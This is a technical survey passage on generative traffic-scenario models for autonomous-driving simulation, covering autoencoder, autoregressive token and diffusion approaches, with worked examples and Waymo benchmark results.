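In the cut-in example, the averaging occurs where the encoder's two Gaussians, around +1 and −1, overlap near 0. Squared error is smallest when the decoder outputs the average of all the futures that share a latent. With lanes 3.5 m apart, the decoder therefore places the car 1.75 m across at z = 0, directly on the lane marking. A car 1.8 m wide straddles the marking for every latent between about −0.14 and 0.14, and a standard Gaussian prior produces such a latent in about 11% of draws. Halving the encoder's standard deviation to 0.25 reduces this to about 3% but raises the penalty from 0.82 to 1.42 nats.

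A prior with two peaks helps without any change to the encoder. If the model draws its latents from the same two Gaussians around +1 and −1, only about 3% of them fall in the bad range. The Mercedes-Benz study did something similar after training, fitting mixtures of Gaussians to the encoder's means and variances and drawing new latents from those. Its β was only 0.001, so training put little pressure on the encoder to stay near the standard prior. The study drew the ten dimensions separately, however, which ignores any dependence between them.

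Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*, build the richer prior into training. They used about 44,600 highway trajectories of six types: cut-ins, cut-outs and cut-throughs, each to the left and to the right. One latent dimension encodes the type, and each type has its own mean there. An extra loss term, proportional to (z − μ)², pulls each recorded trajectory towards the mean for its type. An engineer can then request a cut-in from the left by setting one number. A separate classifier misclassified at most 2% of the trajectories of any type, though some of the generated groups overlapped. The team prefers this design to feeding the type in as an outside condition because, they say, an outside condition can distort how often each type occurs and so make estimates of failure probability unreliable.

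Another remedy is a discrete latent. *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator* (2025) presents a simulator in which each agent has a continuous latent for its behaviour and a discrete one for its intention. A discrete intention has no value halfway between moving in and staying put, so the decoder never has to generate motion from an intermediate one.

Blurring also matters less for paths than for images. The average of several similar cut-ins is still a plausible cut-in, without the jitter that made the adversarial paths hard to use. Averaging causes problems when the result falls between two distinct choices. A decoder that favours averages may also soften sudden braking or swerving, which a safety test needs to reproduce accurately.

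### One latent for the whole scene

A traffic simulator also has to keep the agents' futures consistent with each other. Suppose there is a car on each side of the ego vehicle, and either could move into the gap ahead of it. In the recordings, each car does so half the time, but they never both do so at once. A model that samples each car's future independently puts both cars into the gap in a quarter of its rollouts.

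Suo, Regalado and colleagues (2021), in *TrafficSim*, a simulator from Uber's self-driving unit, addressed this with a latent Z for the whole scene:

P(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z | X) dZ

Here Y is the future of all agents together, and X is the map and past motion. Z has one part for each agent, but the decoder passes information between all the agents, so each agent's plan depends on every part of Z. The decoder adds no randomness, so each draw of Z determines one joint future, in which one car takes the gap and the other stays out.

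TrafficSim runs in closed loop. At each step it draws a new Z, plans several steps ahead for every agent, carries out the first part of the plan and repeats. Training is also closed-loop, and the gradient passes back through the whole simulation, so the model learns how early decisions affect later ones. Early in each training simulation, Z comes from the encoder, which receives the recorded future, and the loss mainly rewards matching the recording. Later, Z comes from the prior, and the loss shifts towards penalizing collisions.

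To calculate the collision loss, Suo and colleagues cover each vehicle with five circles and find the closest two circles between each pair of vehicles. If those circles overlap, they add 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂) to the loss, where d is the distance between their centres and r₁ and r₂ are their radii. For example, two circles of radius 0.9 m whose centres are 1.2 m apart add 1 − 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.33.

TrafficSim reconstructed recorded scenarios more accurately than the rule-based, forecasting and imitation models that Suo and colleagues tested. They also trained a better motion planner with its traffic, and ran the simulation up to four times as fast by carrying out several steps of each plan at once. These results came two years before the realism meta-metric, so they cannot be compared with current scores. The collision loss also discourages the model from simulating rare crashes, a drawback Montali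 and colleagues later warned of.

### A destination and a personality

TrafficSim draws a new latent at every step, so a driver can be cautious at one moment and pushy at the next. *TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each agent two lasting properties, a destination and a "personality", which is a latent of 16 numbers that stays fixed for the whole rollout. Given these, the rollout involves no further randomness.

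The destination is a stretch of lane or path the agent is heading for, which differs from its last recorded position. If a recording ends with a car waiting at a red light, the car's last position is the stop line. A driving policy trained to reach that point would learn to stop because it had arrived, not because the light was red. The team therefore extended each recorded path along the map to estimate where the road user was going.

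The personality comes from a conditional variational autoencoder. Its training ignores the Kullback-Leibler penalty below a set threshold, so the penalty does not push the latent all the way to empty. The model has fewer than 3 million parameters, and one graphics card can run 16 simulations of 64 agents in parallel at about 10 ms per step.

Its forecasts were less accurate than those of open-loop models. On Waymo's motion prediction leaderboard, the final position in its best forecast was on average 3.10 m from the recorded one, compared with 1.21 m for SceneTransformer, an open-loop model. Its predicted paths overlapped with other road users slightly less often (14.5% compared with 14.7%).

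When the model received only the past, the best of six rollouts was on average 1.29 m from the recorded path. When the latent personality came from the complete recording, a single rollout was 0.96 m away. Supplying the true destination alone left the error at 1.29 m, so most of the improvement probably came from the personality. But the personality's 16 numbers have room for more than a driving style, and an encoder that receives the whole future can use them to store facts about that particular drive.

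*TrafficBots V1.5* (2024) says the first version lagged behind other models because it used one shared coordinate frame for the whole scene. In that frame, the same cut-in has different coordinates on different roads, and the network has to learn that they are alike. The newer version encodes positions relative to each other. It scores 0.6988 on the 2025 realism meta-metric, well below the leaders at about 0.786.

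### Adjustable behaviour in 2026

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, argue that earlier autoencoder simulators could vary behaviour but could not steer it towards a chosen driving style. In their simulator, CNeVA, each agent's latent has four dimensions with fixed meanings: safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. The simulator scores every recorded agent on each dimension, subtracting points for behaviour such as close approaches, driving off the road and high speed, then rescales the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

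CNeVA needs no encoder network, because the variational objective has an exact solution here. For an agent with score G in one dimension, the model maximizes

μG − ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is largest at μ = G and σ = 1. An agent with a speed score of 1 therefore gets a label drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Since the scores themselves have a standard deviation of 1, about half the variance of these labels is noise. The decoder is a rectified flow, a close relative of the diffusion model, which turns noise into motion in ten steps. CNeVA thus has the objective of a variational autoencoder but little of the classic architecture.

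It scores 0.7145 on Waymo's 2025 test server. SMART-R1, one of the leaders, scores 0.7855, and the benchmark's weights show where the difference of 0.071 comes from:

| Feature group | Weight | CNeVA | SMART-R1 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.20 | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| Interaction | 0.45 | 0.748 | 0.811 | 0.028 |
| Map | 0.35 | 0.809 | 0.919 | 0.039 |

CNeVA's accelerations and turns are almost as human-like as those of SMART-R1, and nearly all of the gap in score comes from the two groups of metrics that include collisions and off-road driving. Lu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over the 8 s rollout, since they did not train the model in closed loop. On the validation data, 32.5% of CNeVA's agents were off the road, compared with about 17% in the recordings. Its score of 0.7145 relied on guidance during generation and on selecting the best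 of 128 candidates, so unselected samples would probably score lower.

A developer can adjust each agent's behaviour through the model's latent dimensions. Raising one latent dimension by one standard deviation, with guidance, improved the corresponding score by 8.15 for speed and 8.76 for acceleration, but only by 0.66 for safety and 0.61 for keeping to the road. A higher speed score means slower driving, and an early version of the model raised this score by making 76% of the steered agents stand still. In the final version, they keep about 95% of the recorded speed.

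Two of these results are weaker than they look. The improvement in keeping to the road appears only on the measure used in training, which compares each agent with others in a similar setting. Steering slightly increased actual off-road driving. For acceleration, the published results list a change of 4.77 even without steering, although the text describes the unsteered changes as near zero. With the latent alone and no guidance, the change was 4.19, so it is unclear how much the latent contributes.

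### Autoencoders inside other generators

Many generators now use an autoencoder to compress scenarios for another model. The Mercedes-Benz network compresses the 300 numbers that describe a cut-in into ten, which are much easier for a second model to generate. The Volvo team's AE-GAN and TimeGAN both pair an autoencoder with an adversarial network, and latent diffusion pairs one with a diffusion model. Song and colleagues also list VQ-VAE among the main variants. Its latents are entries from a learned, fixed vocabulary, and an autoregressive model can generate these entries one after another.

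Compression limits the second model, because everything it generates passes through the autoencoder's decoder. If the autoencoder smooths away a sharp swerve when it rebuilds a recording, the second model cannot restore it. The autoencoder reconstructs rare manoeuvres least accurately. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner found that the reconstruction error for cut-throughs to the left was almost six times that for cut-outs to the left, which they attribute to the small number of recorded examples.

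## The case for autoregressive models

An autoregressive model draws a scenario piece by piece, each from an explicit probability distribution, so it does not need a latent variable for the whole scenario. It can also calculate the exact probability of any sequence of pieces, whereas a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound and a plain adversarial network gives no estimate. If the model generates the pieces in time order, it also suits closed-loop simulation.

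### The chain rule

Any joint probability can be written as a product of conditional ones. For a scenario with pieces x₁ to xₙ and given information c,

p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly. Errors enter only because a network has to estimate the factors.

A cut-in might consist of three motion tokens, each a half-second movement. The car in the next lane first keeps its lane, with probability 0.6. It then starts to move towards the ego vehicle's lane, with probability 0.05, since few drivers do this at any given moment. Once it has started, it continues across with probability 0.5. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015, so a developer who waited for this exact cut-in would need about 67 rollouts on average.

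Training raises the probability of the recorded sequences by minimizing the sum of the negative log probabilities of their steps. For this cut-in, the sum is 0.51 + 3.00 + 0.69 = 4.20, and over two thirds of it comes from the step where the driver starts to cut in.

The figure of 0.015 depends on the vocabulary of movement tokens. If every token were split into two equally likely finer ones, the same cut-in would have a probability of 0.015 / 8, or about 0.002. To estimate the risk of a cut-in, one therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that count as one.

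### Placing agents one by one

In scene initialisation, autoregressive models generate a scene agent by agent. SceneGen (2021) starts from the map and the ego vehicle and adds one agent at a time, each conditional on those already placed, until it draws a stop token. The stop token lets the number of agents vary between scenes. A constant stop probability of 0.1 before each new agent would give nine agents on average, but a trained model can raise the probability as the road fills up. The chain rule holds for any order of agents, and since agents have no natural order, the designers have to choose one.

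TrafficGen (2022) generates a long path for each vehicle. UniGen, from Waymo, bases each new agent's position and path on the agents already present and their paths. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Simformer* that both systems make it harder to produce varied scenes and to scale up by treating positions and paths as continuous variables.

Generating a full path for each agent in turn also limits how agents can interact. The first agent's path is complete before the second agent is added. If the second car cuts in ahead of the first, the first cannot brake in response, so the model has to find a cut-in that fits the first car's path.

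### Why the order of time matters

Motion models avoid this by generating each time step for every agent before moving to the next. In *Trajeglish*, Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023) derive this order from the needs of closed-loop testing. When the sequence is ordered by time, the software under test can fill in the ego vehicle's entries while the model samples the rest.

Generating motion in time order also prevents vehicles from reacting to events that have not happened yet. If the ego vehicle will brake after 3 s, a model that receives its whole future path as input can make the car behind brake after 2 s. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) rule this out in *MotionLM*, a forecasting model from Waymo, by letting each token depend only on earlier ones. They concede that this does not make the model causal. If two recorded drivers braked for an obstacle missing from the data, the model may still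 treat one as reacting to the other.

### A vocabulary of movements

Philion and colleagues build their vocabulary with a method they call k-disks. They collect many recorded movements, each a change in position and heading over one time step, and pick one at random for the vocabulary. They then delete every other movement within a set distance of it, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. The distance between two movements is the average distance between the corresponding corners of the agent's box. For a car 4.8 m long and 1.8 m wide, a 5° difference in heading alone gives a distance of about 22 cm.

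With 384 tokens of 0.1 s each, the average rounding error is about 1 cm. K-means, which represents each cluster by its average, generally gave larger errors.

SMART (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the model behind many leading entries on Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark, applies k-disks to half-second movements, so an 8 s rollout takes 16 tokens per agent. If rounding made every token 5 cm too short, a car would end up 80 cm behind its recorded position after 16 tokens. To keep such errors from adding up, Wu, Gao and colleagues choose each token starting from the position that the previous tokens have reached, so a car that has fallen behind tends to get a slightly longer movement next.

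MotionLM uses a regular grid instead of clusters. Each half-second movement has 13 possible values in each of two directions, which gives 169 tokens. The values describe the change from the previous movement, so a car that travels 10 m and then another 10 m in the same direction gets the token for zero. Since most driving is steady, this small vocabulary can represent much of it.

The choice of vocabulary affects a model's scores. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, found that SMART's published vocabulary limited its motion scores, and improved them by clustering a larger set of recorded movements. TrajTok adds hand-written rules to the vocabulary. According to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, TrajTok scores 0.7852 on the 2025 realism meta-metric and keeps to the road well,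 but the rules make its movements less human-like.

### Predicting the next token

SMART is a transformer with about 7 million parameters in its small version. At each step it combines an agent's earlier tokens with information about the other agents within 50 m and the surrounding road, which is split into pieces at most 5 m long. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the simulator draws one, often from only the few dozen most likely.

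Sampling from a list of options avoids the averaging seen in autoencoders, because the model can assign almost no probability to a path along the lane marking. Wu and colleagues point out that probabilities over such a list can represent a distribution of any shape, whereas a model that outputs a few bell curves may have too few to do so.

SMART is also fast because it stores the results of earlier steps instead of recalculating them. Each step takes 5 to 20 ms and covers half a second of traffic.

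Wu and colleagues also tested whether larger models do better, as they do in language. They trained versions with 1 million to 101 million parameters on about a billion motion tokens, and found that prediction loss scaled as model size to the power −0.157. Going from 7 million to 101 million parameters should therefore cut the loss by about a third. Closed-loop realism improved very little, however, with the score on the 2024 realism meta-metric rising from 0.7591 for the smaller of these two models to 0.7614 for the larger.

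Transfer to new places was more encouraging. A version trained only on nuPlan, a dataset whose areas do not overlap with Waymo's, scored 0.7210 on Waymo's 2024 benchmark. Breaking the map into tokens helped this transfer but slightly lowered the scores of models trained on Waymo's own data, perhaps because the tokens lose fine details of the road.

### Agents that move at the same moment

The chain rule also requires an order for agents within a time step. MotionLM and SMART avoid choosing one by drawing all the agents' next tokens independently, given the shared past. If each of two cars beside the same gap has a 0.05 chance of starting to move in, the probability that both start in the same step is 0.0025. Half a second later, each car's move is part of the other's input, and either can pull back. The error therefore lasts for one token, whereas a model that draws whole futures independently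 leaves both cars in the gap. Seff and colleagues add that drivers need at least 500 ms to release the accelerator when a car ahead brakes, which leaves little time for real interaction within a step.

Trajeglish draws a token for one agent at a time, and each token depends on those already drawn in the same step. Philion and colleagues tested the effect of this dependence by letting the model control some vehicles while the rest replayed their recorded movements. The controlled vehicles stayed closer to their recorded paths when their tokens were drawn last rather than first, though the team describes the effect as weak in general. Drawing in sequence also takes longer. With 64 agents and ten steps a second, an 8 s rollout takes 5,120 successive draws, compared with 16 rounds of simultaneous draws in SMART. Trajeglish's formula also lets traffic respond to the ego vehicle's move within the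 same tenth of a second, which Waymo's formula for closed-loop simulation excludes.

Trajeglish led the Sim Agents leaderboard when it appeared, scoring 0.5339 against 0.5168 for the next entry under the rules of the time. It scored higher than that entry on interaction (0.581 against 0.529) and on keeping to the road, but lower on motion. This fits the argument for generating traffic in time order, though the two models also differed in other ways.

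### Compounding error

A next-token model receives the recorded past during training, but in simulation it receives a past that it generated itself, including any mistakes. Suppose it picks a sensible token for an agent 99% of the time. The chance that all 16 of the agent's tokens in an 8 s rollout are sensible is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. For 20 agents, the chance that every token is sensible is about 4%. At ten tokens a second, the chance for a single agent is only 45%. Real rollouts can be worse than this because each mistake makes the next more likely, as in behavioural cloning.

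Trajeglish and SMART both add some form of small random error to the recorded paths during training, so that the model can learn to recover from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of this method on 2% of Waymo's validation data, and none beat the model trained without added errors, which scored 0.7581. They suspect this is because random errors don't resemble the model's own mistakes.

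Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniMM* that tokenized models already get some practice of this kind. Because each token starts from the position that earlier tokens have reached, the training data contain slightly wrong positions paired with the recorded continuation. Models with continuous outputs had mostly been trained on exact recordings. When trained on similarly altered data, the continuous models matched or exceeded the tokenized ones, and one type was highly competitive with only six possible futures per step. This weakens the claim that the family works because of its discrete vocabulary, but not the case for autoregression, since the continuous models also generate traffic step by step.

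### Fine-tuning on the model's own driving

Tokenizing recordings introduces only rounding errors, while a model in closed loop can drift much further. Letting the model drive freely during training creates a different problem, because the recorded path is the only available target. If the recorded car turns left at a junction and the model's car goes straight on, training would teach the model's car to swerve back across the junction.

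Zhang and colleagues solve this with CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". At each step, the model lists its K most likely tokens, and the simulator carries out the one that ends nearest to the recorded next position. The car turns left as recorded, but with the model's small errors. The training target is the token from the entire vocabulary that would bring the car closest to the recorded path. With K = 1 the car follows the model alone, and with K equal to the vocabulary size it follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow.

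Fine-tuning worked better with a larger K, up to a point. On the same 2% of the validation data, K = 5 lowered the score from 0.7581 to 0.7423, while K = 32 raised it to 0.7616 and K = 40 to 0.7617. Sampling freely from the five most likely tokens lowered it to 0.6478.

On the 2024 leaderboard, a 7-million-parameter SMART model with CAT-K scored 0.7702, ahead of the 101-million-parameter version at 0.7614. This was 0.0111 higher than the small model's published score. But when Zhang and colleagues tuned the small model's ordinary training as carefully as they could, it reached 0.7671 without CAT-K, so CAT-K accounts for about 0.0031 of the gain and better tuning for the rest.

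Applying CAT-K to a model that drives only the ego vehicle and outputs continuous movements reduced the model's collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2%, which suggests that the method improves driving and not just the benchmark score.

### Rewarding whole rollouts

CAT-K still trains the model to imitate one token at a time. Collisions and off-road driving are properties of a whole rollout, and because they are yes-or-no outcomes, they provide no usable gradient for training. SMART-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which does not need that gradient. It generates complete rollouts, scores each with the realism meta-metric and subtracts 0.77, roughly the starting model's average. A rollout that scores 0.79 gets +0.02, so training makes its tokens more likely, while one that scores 0.75 gets −0.02, so its tokens become less likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point,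 and CAT-K training comes both before and after this stage.

On the 2025 metric, the base model scores 0.7814, the CAT-K version 0.7846 and SMART-R1 0.7858. SMART-R1's gain over the CAT-K version is small, and about 0.0008 of the 0.0012 comes from off-road driving, one of the two features that Cornelisse distrusts. SMART-R1 was trained directly on that feature.

Results were mixed on a measure outside the reward, the distance between the recorded path and the closest of the 32 rollouts. This distance fell from 1.31 m to 1.29 m on the test data, but in the smaller experiments of *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, adding reinforcement learning after CAT-K raised it from 1.40 m to 1.42 m. More common reinforcement learning algorithms lowered even the realism score.

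Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, avoid training on the benchmark's own score. Their system, R1Sim, multiplies two terms at each step:

r = s · exp(−α · d)

Here s is −1 if the agent collides and +1 otherwise, d is the distance from the recorded position, and α sets how quickly the reward fades with distance. An agent that avoids collision gets a higher reward the closer it stays to the recorded position. Oddly, a collision far from that position is penalized less than one close to it.

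R1Sim also changes how many tokens the simulator may choose from. It allows more when the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy H of its probabilities:

K = 16 + 64 / (1 + e^(−H))

When the model is certain, H is 0 and K is 48. When two tokens split the probability equally, H is 0.69 and K is about 59. K approaches 80 as H grows and never reaches its nominal minimum of 16. In the team's tests, a wider choice improved scores in difficult scenes and lowered them in easy ones, which supports the idea behind the formula.

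After one pass through the training data, R1Sim raised the small SMART model's score from 0.7591 to 0.7675 on the 2024 version of the metric. On a model already trained with CAT-K, it raised the score only from 0.7687 to 0.7688. The two methods probably correct many of the same errors, so combining them adds little.

### The 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge

SimFormer, which won Waymo's 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge, combines the two uses of autoregression by placing agents and moving them with a single transformer. It has four vocabularies:

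| Vocabulary | Tokens | Method | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1,024 | k-means | place relative to the ego vehicle |
| Size | 256 | regular grid | length and width |
| Starting motion | 256 | regular grid | speed and heading |
| Trajectory | 2,048 | k-disks | half-second movement |

For each agent, SimFormer draws a type, a position, a size and a starting motion, and then a series of trajectory tokens. The benchmark's 91 time steps take 18 trajectory tokens, so each agent needs about 22 tokens. The model needs no stop token to end agent creation, because the benchmark specifies the number of agents of each type. To keep the first movement consistent with the starting speed and heading, Wang and colleagues estimate the agent's recent motion from its starting state and pick the trajectory token that matches best.

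SimFormer scored 0.6623, against 0.6604 for UniTSG and 0.6185 for OffReg-IDM. Nearly all of SimFormer's 0.0019 lead over UniTSG comes from interaction, where it scored 0.7417 against 0.7378. Its lead over OffReg-IDM is more than twenty times as large, and half of that lead comes from the map features.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the traffic would react to new driving software. According to Wang and colleagues, each agent's tokens depend on the agents generated before it, so an early agent cannot respond to a later one. The benchmark does not penalize this directly, because it compares distributions of behaviour over the whole scene with the recording.

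### Traffic beyond 8 seconds

Both Waymo benchmarks leave out road users who arrive later. This does not work in a longer simulation, because with a fixed set of agents the ego vehicle would soon be driving on an empty road.

Autoregressive models can add agents during a simulation without changing their basic method, since a new agent is another part of the sequence. InfGen alternates between moving the existing agents and adding new ones. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, do the same in a simulator called RosettaSim. At each step, RosettaSim first draws a movement for every existing agent in parallel. It then adds new agents one at a time, drawing a type, a cell on a grid around the ego vehicle and a heading for each, until it draws a stop token. A hand-written rule determines when agents leave, and the model does not generate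 a starting speed for new ones.

RosettaSim contains a small language model, Qwen2.5, trained on ordinary text. Xiao and colleagues justify this by comparing the frequencies of motion tokens to those of words. A few tokens, such as standing still or cruising, account for most of the data, while sharp turns are rare. Their tests only slightly support this idea. With full fine-tuning, the language model raised the realism score from 0.7631 to 0.7658 on a small validation set. A network of the same design with random starting weights achieved 63% of that gain, so the training on text added about 0.001.

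Long rollouts also need a different score, because generated agents no longer correspond to recorded ones. Earlier work compared generated rollouts with the entire validation set, which penalizes fast traffic because most recordings are slow. Xiao and colleagues cut each rollout into short segments and compare each with the most similar recorded segments, which they find using a variational autoencoder. On 8 s rollouts, where the standard metric is available, the new score correlated with it at 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the older approach.

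They combine this measure of behaviour with a measure of how many agents enter and leave, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. The results for rollouts of 31.1 s are:

| Simulator | Entering and leaving | Behaviour | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RosettaSim | 0.7846 | 0.7414 | 0.7624 |
| SMART | 0.7175 | 0.7602 | 0.7383 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7191 | 0.7581 | 0.7381 |
| InfGen | 0.7637 | 0.6973 | 0.7290 |

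SMART adds no agents, yet it beats InfGen overall and has the best behaviour score. Xiao and colleagues explain that its roads empty over time, which leaves fewer chances to collide. This is plausible, but it also means that the behaviour score cannot show how well a model drives in traffic of realistic density. RosettaSim scores 0.766 on the interaction part of the behaviour score and SMART scores 0.828, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from busier roads and how much from worse driving.

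## The case for diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with a complete scenario made of random numbers and corrects every agent and every moment together, in repeated passes, until the result resembles recorded traffic. An autoregressive model generates a scenario in some order, so it cannot adjust the earlier parts to fit the later ones. Advocates of diffusion models expect the agents' movements to be consistent with one another, because if two cars head for the same gap, the model can still move both of them. They also point out that a model trained on whole scenes can fill in whichever part of a scene is missing.

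### Adding noise and removing it

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SceneDiffuser*, train a Waymo simulator on recordings that they have deliberately spoiled. They take a recorded number x, such as a scaled position, and mix it with a number ε drawn from a standard Gaussian:

z = αx + σε, with α = cos(πt/2) and σ = sin(πt/2)

The noise level t runs from 0, which leaves the recording intact, to 1, which leaves only noise. At t = 0.5, the recording and the noise each have a weight of 0.707, so a recorded value of 1.0 with a noise draw of 0.4 becomes 0.707 × 1.0 + 0.707 × 0.4 = 0.99.

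The network receives the noisy value, the noise level and context such as the map, and must estimate the recorded value. Suppose it estimates the noise as 0.3 instead of 0.4. The recovered value is then (0.99 − 0.707 × 0.3) / 0.707 = 1.1, so an error of 0.1 in the noise causes an error of 0.1 in the value. The same noise error has a much larger effect closer to pure noise. At t = 0.9, where the weights are 0.156 and 0.988, it shifts the recovered value by 0.63. At t = 1 the calculation would divide by zero.

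SceneDiffuser's network therefore estimates a combination of the two numbers, v = αε − σx, from which the clean value follows without any division:

x̂ = αz − σv̂

In the example, the true v is 0.707 × (0.4 − 1.0) = −0.42, and the recovered value of 1.1 corresponds to an estimate v̂ of −0.57. Training minimizes the average squared error of v̂ over recordings, noise levels and noise draws. This is ordinary regression, with no second network to balance against the first and no latent variable that could end up carrying no information.

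To generate a scenario, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1. The network estimates the clean scenario, and a simple sampler mixes that estimate with fresh noise at a slightly lower level, then repeats the process. After the estimate of 1.1 at t = 0.5, moving to t = 0.25 would give 0.924 × 1.1 = 1.02, plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.38. SceneDiffuser uses a more elaborate solver and takes 16 denoising steps. Between steps, guidance and hard constraints push the sample towards a goal.

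The cut-in example shows why one denoising step is not enough. Let x be +1 if the car in the next lane moves in ahead of the ego vehicle and −1 if it stays where it is, with equal probability. Squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average of all the futures that could have produced the noisy value z, which here is tanh(αz/σ²). For z = 0.5, this is 0.08 at t = 0.9, 0.61 at t = 0.5 and 0.996 at t = 0.25. The first estimate puts the car almost on the lane marking, as a blurred autoencoder output would, and the later ones move towards +1, the cut-in. An autoencoder's decoder runs only once, so it cannot refine its output in this way.

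### One table for every task

SceneDiffuser stores a scene as a table with a row for each agent and a column for each time step. Each cell holds the agent's three-dimensional position, heading, length, width, height and type. With 128 agents, 91 time steps and four possible types, the table holds about 128,000 numbers. Jiang and colleagues rescale them all to a size similar to the noise. They measure positions from the ego vehicle's position just before the simulation starts and divide by 80 m, so a car 15 m ahead has the value 0.19.

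A second table of the same shape, the mask, marks which cells the developer supplies. After every denoising step, the sampler overwrites those cells with their known values, and the network adjusts the others to fit. The choice of mask determines what the model does:

| Use | Supplied cells | Generated cells |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | the past second of every agent | all the futures |
| Initialiser | none, or the full paths of some agents | everything about the remaining agents |
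| Editor | selected features at selected times | the rest of the scene |

A developer could add a motorcyclist that cuts in by supplying its type, its current position and its position 3 s later, and leaving the model to generate the path between them. Randomly withholding features, agents and time steps during training prepares the model for this.

A developer can also edit a recording without a mask by adding noise up to a chosen level and letting the model remove it. At t = 0.25 each value keeps 92% of its weight, so the result is a close variant of the recorded scene. A higher noise level gives a looser variant. The method serves the same purpose as encoding a near miss with an autoencoder and changing its latent, but the developer controls only how much the scene changes, not what changes.

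Using one network for all these tasks saves effort and also seems to improve the network. When Jiang and colleagues trained a version on prediction alone, without the other tasks and random masks, its realism score was 2% lower and its collision rate 40% higher than the multi-task network's.

SceneDiffuser does less well at creating scenes from nothing. On a version of the realism meta-metric that pools all the agents in a scene, its medium-sized model scored 0.516 and its large one 0.549, while recorded scenes scored 0.593. Much of the shortfall came from the metric's collision component, on which the medium model's likelihood was 0.692, against 0.875 for recorded scenes. The test was also easier than real initialisation, because the model was given the number of agents in each recorded scene and when each was visible.

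### Whether the agents agree

SceneDiffuser's network alternates between relating the moments of one agent's path to each other and relating the agents to each other. Removing the part that relates agents tripled the collision rate and cut the realism score by 14.5%. This confirms that agents need information about one another, but an autoregressive model also gives them that information.

*Versatile Scene-Consistent Traffic Scenario Generation as Optimization with Diffusion* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing the advocates' claim. Its model, Versatile Behavior Diffusion, adds noise to each agent's acceleration and turning rate instead of its position. A simple vehicle model converts the denoised controls into a path, so a generated car cannot jump sideways.

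Denoising can be interpreted as optimization. The network in effect learns the gradient of the log probability, which is the direction to change the controls in order to make the whole scene more like recorded traffic. Each denoising step moves all the agents' controls in that direction at once. If two cars are about to take the same gap, the sampler slightly adjusts the controls of one or both, because that makes the scene more probable.

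The same system includes a predictor that lists 64 possible paths for each agent separately. In 500 interactive scenes, sampling each agent's path from its own list led to collisions in 5.6% of cases and off-road driving in 6.2%. Huang and colleagues also took the end point of each agent's most likely path as its goal and used the diffusion model to generate all the agents' movements together. Collisions fell to 2.2% and off-road driving to 1.3%.

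The comparison is imperfect because the joint version used only the most likely end points, while the baseline also drew unlikely paths. On the full Waymo benchmark, the difference was much smaller. Under the rules at the time, the diffusion model scored 0.6342 and the separate predictor 0.6315. On the interaction features, they scored 0.726 and 0.718. Joint generation produces more consistent scenes, but it has only a slight effect on the benchmark score.

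Agreement also depends on who controls the ego vehicle. Rahmani and colleagues call a simulator centralised if one model produces the next states of all agents, and both of these models fit that description. In a test, however, the ego vehicle is controlled by its own software, and a plan that was consistent for all agents may no longer be consistent after the software brakes.

### Three ways to roll out a scene

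Jiang and colleagues tested three ways of turning a diffusion model into a simulator, using the same trained network for all of them.

One-shot generation denoises the whole 8 s future once, in open loop. Full re-denoising works in closed loop, replanning at every time step. The model generates a complete 8 s plan from fresh noise, executes the first 0.1 s and discards the rest. With 16 denoising steps per plan and 80 plans, a single rollout takes 1,280 network calls.

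Discarding plans wastes compute and also makes the simulation less realistic. Suppose that in half the plans the car in the next lane cuts in, and in the other half it stays in its lane. If the model samples a new plan every 0.1 s, the car starts to move over, returns, and starts again. Recorded drivers don't do this, so the model has to predict from situations that aren't in its training data, and its errors compound.

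Amortised diffusion keeps the plan and refines it as the simulation runs. It works as follows:

1. A warm-up of 16 denoising steps produces an initial 8 s plan.
2. The simulator adds noise to the plan, with more noise for later moments. The next moment gets almost none, a moment 4 s ahead gets the halfway level of the worked example, and the end of the plan is pure noise.
3. One network call cleans the whole plan slightly.
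4. The simulator carries out the next 0.1 s, which is now clean, shifts the plan forward and adds a new moment of pure noise at the far end.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, with the noise renewed at the levels that fit the shifted plan.

Each moment enters the plan as noise 8 s ahead, and the network makes about 80 small corrections to it before the simulator executes it. The agents' near future is nearly settled while their distant future stays open, much as it is for human drivers. In training, half of the examples have noise that increases further into the future, and the other half have the same noise level throughout.

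The realism scores are on the 2024 version of the meta-metric:

| Method | Network calls per 8 s rollout | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot (open loop) | 16 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
| Full re-denoising, 10 Hz | 1,280 | 0.492 | not reported |
| Amortised, 10 Hz | 96 | 0.673 | 0.703 |

Amortised diffusion needs one network call per simulated step where full re-denoising needs 16, so Jiang and colleagues report a 16-fold saving. The warm-up reduces this to about 13-fold over a whole rollout. The gain in realism matters more, since full re-denoising at 10 Hz scored not far above agents that keep a constant velocity (0.381).

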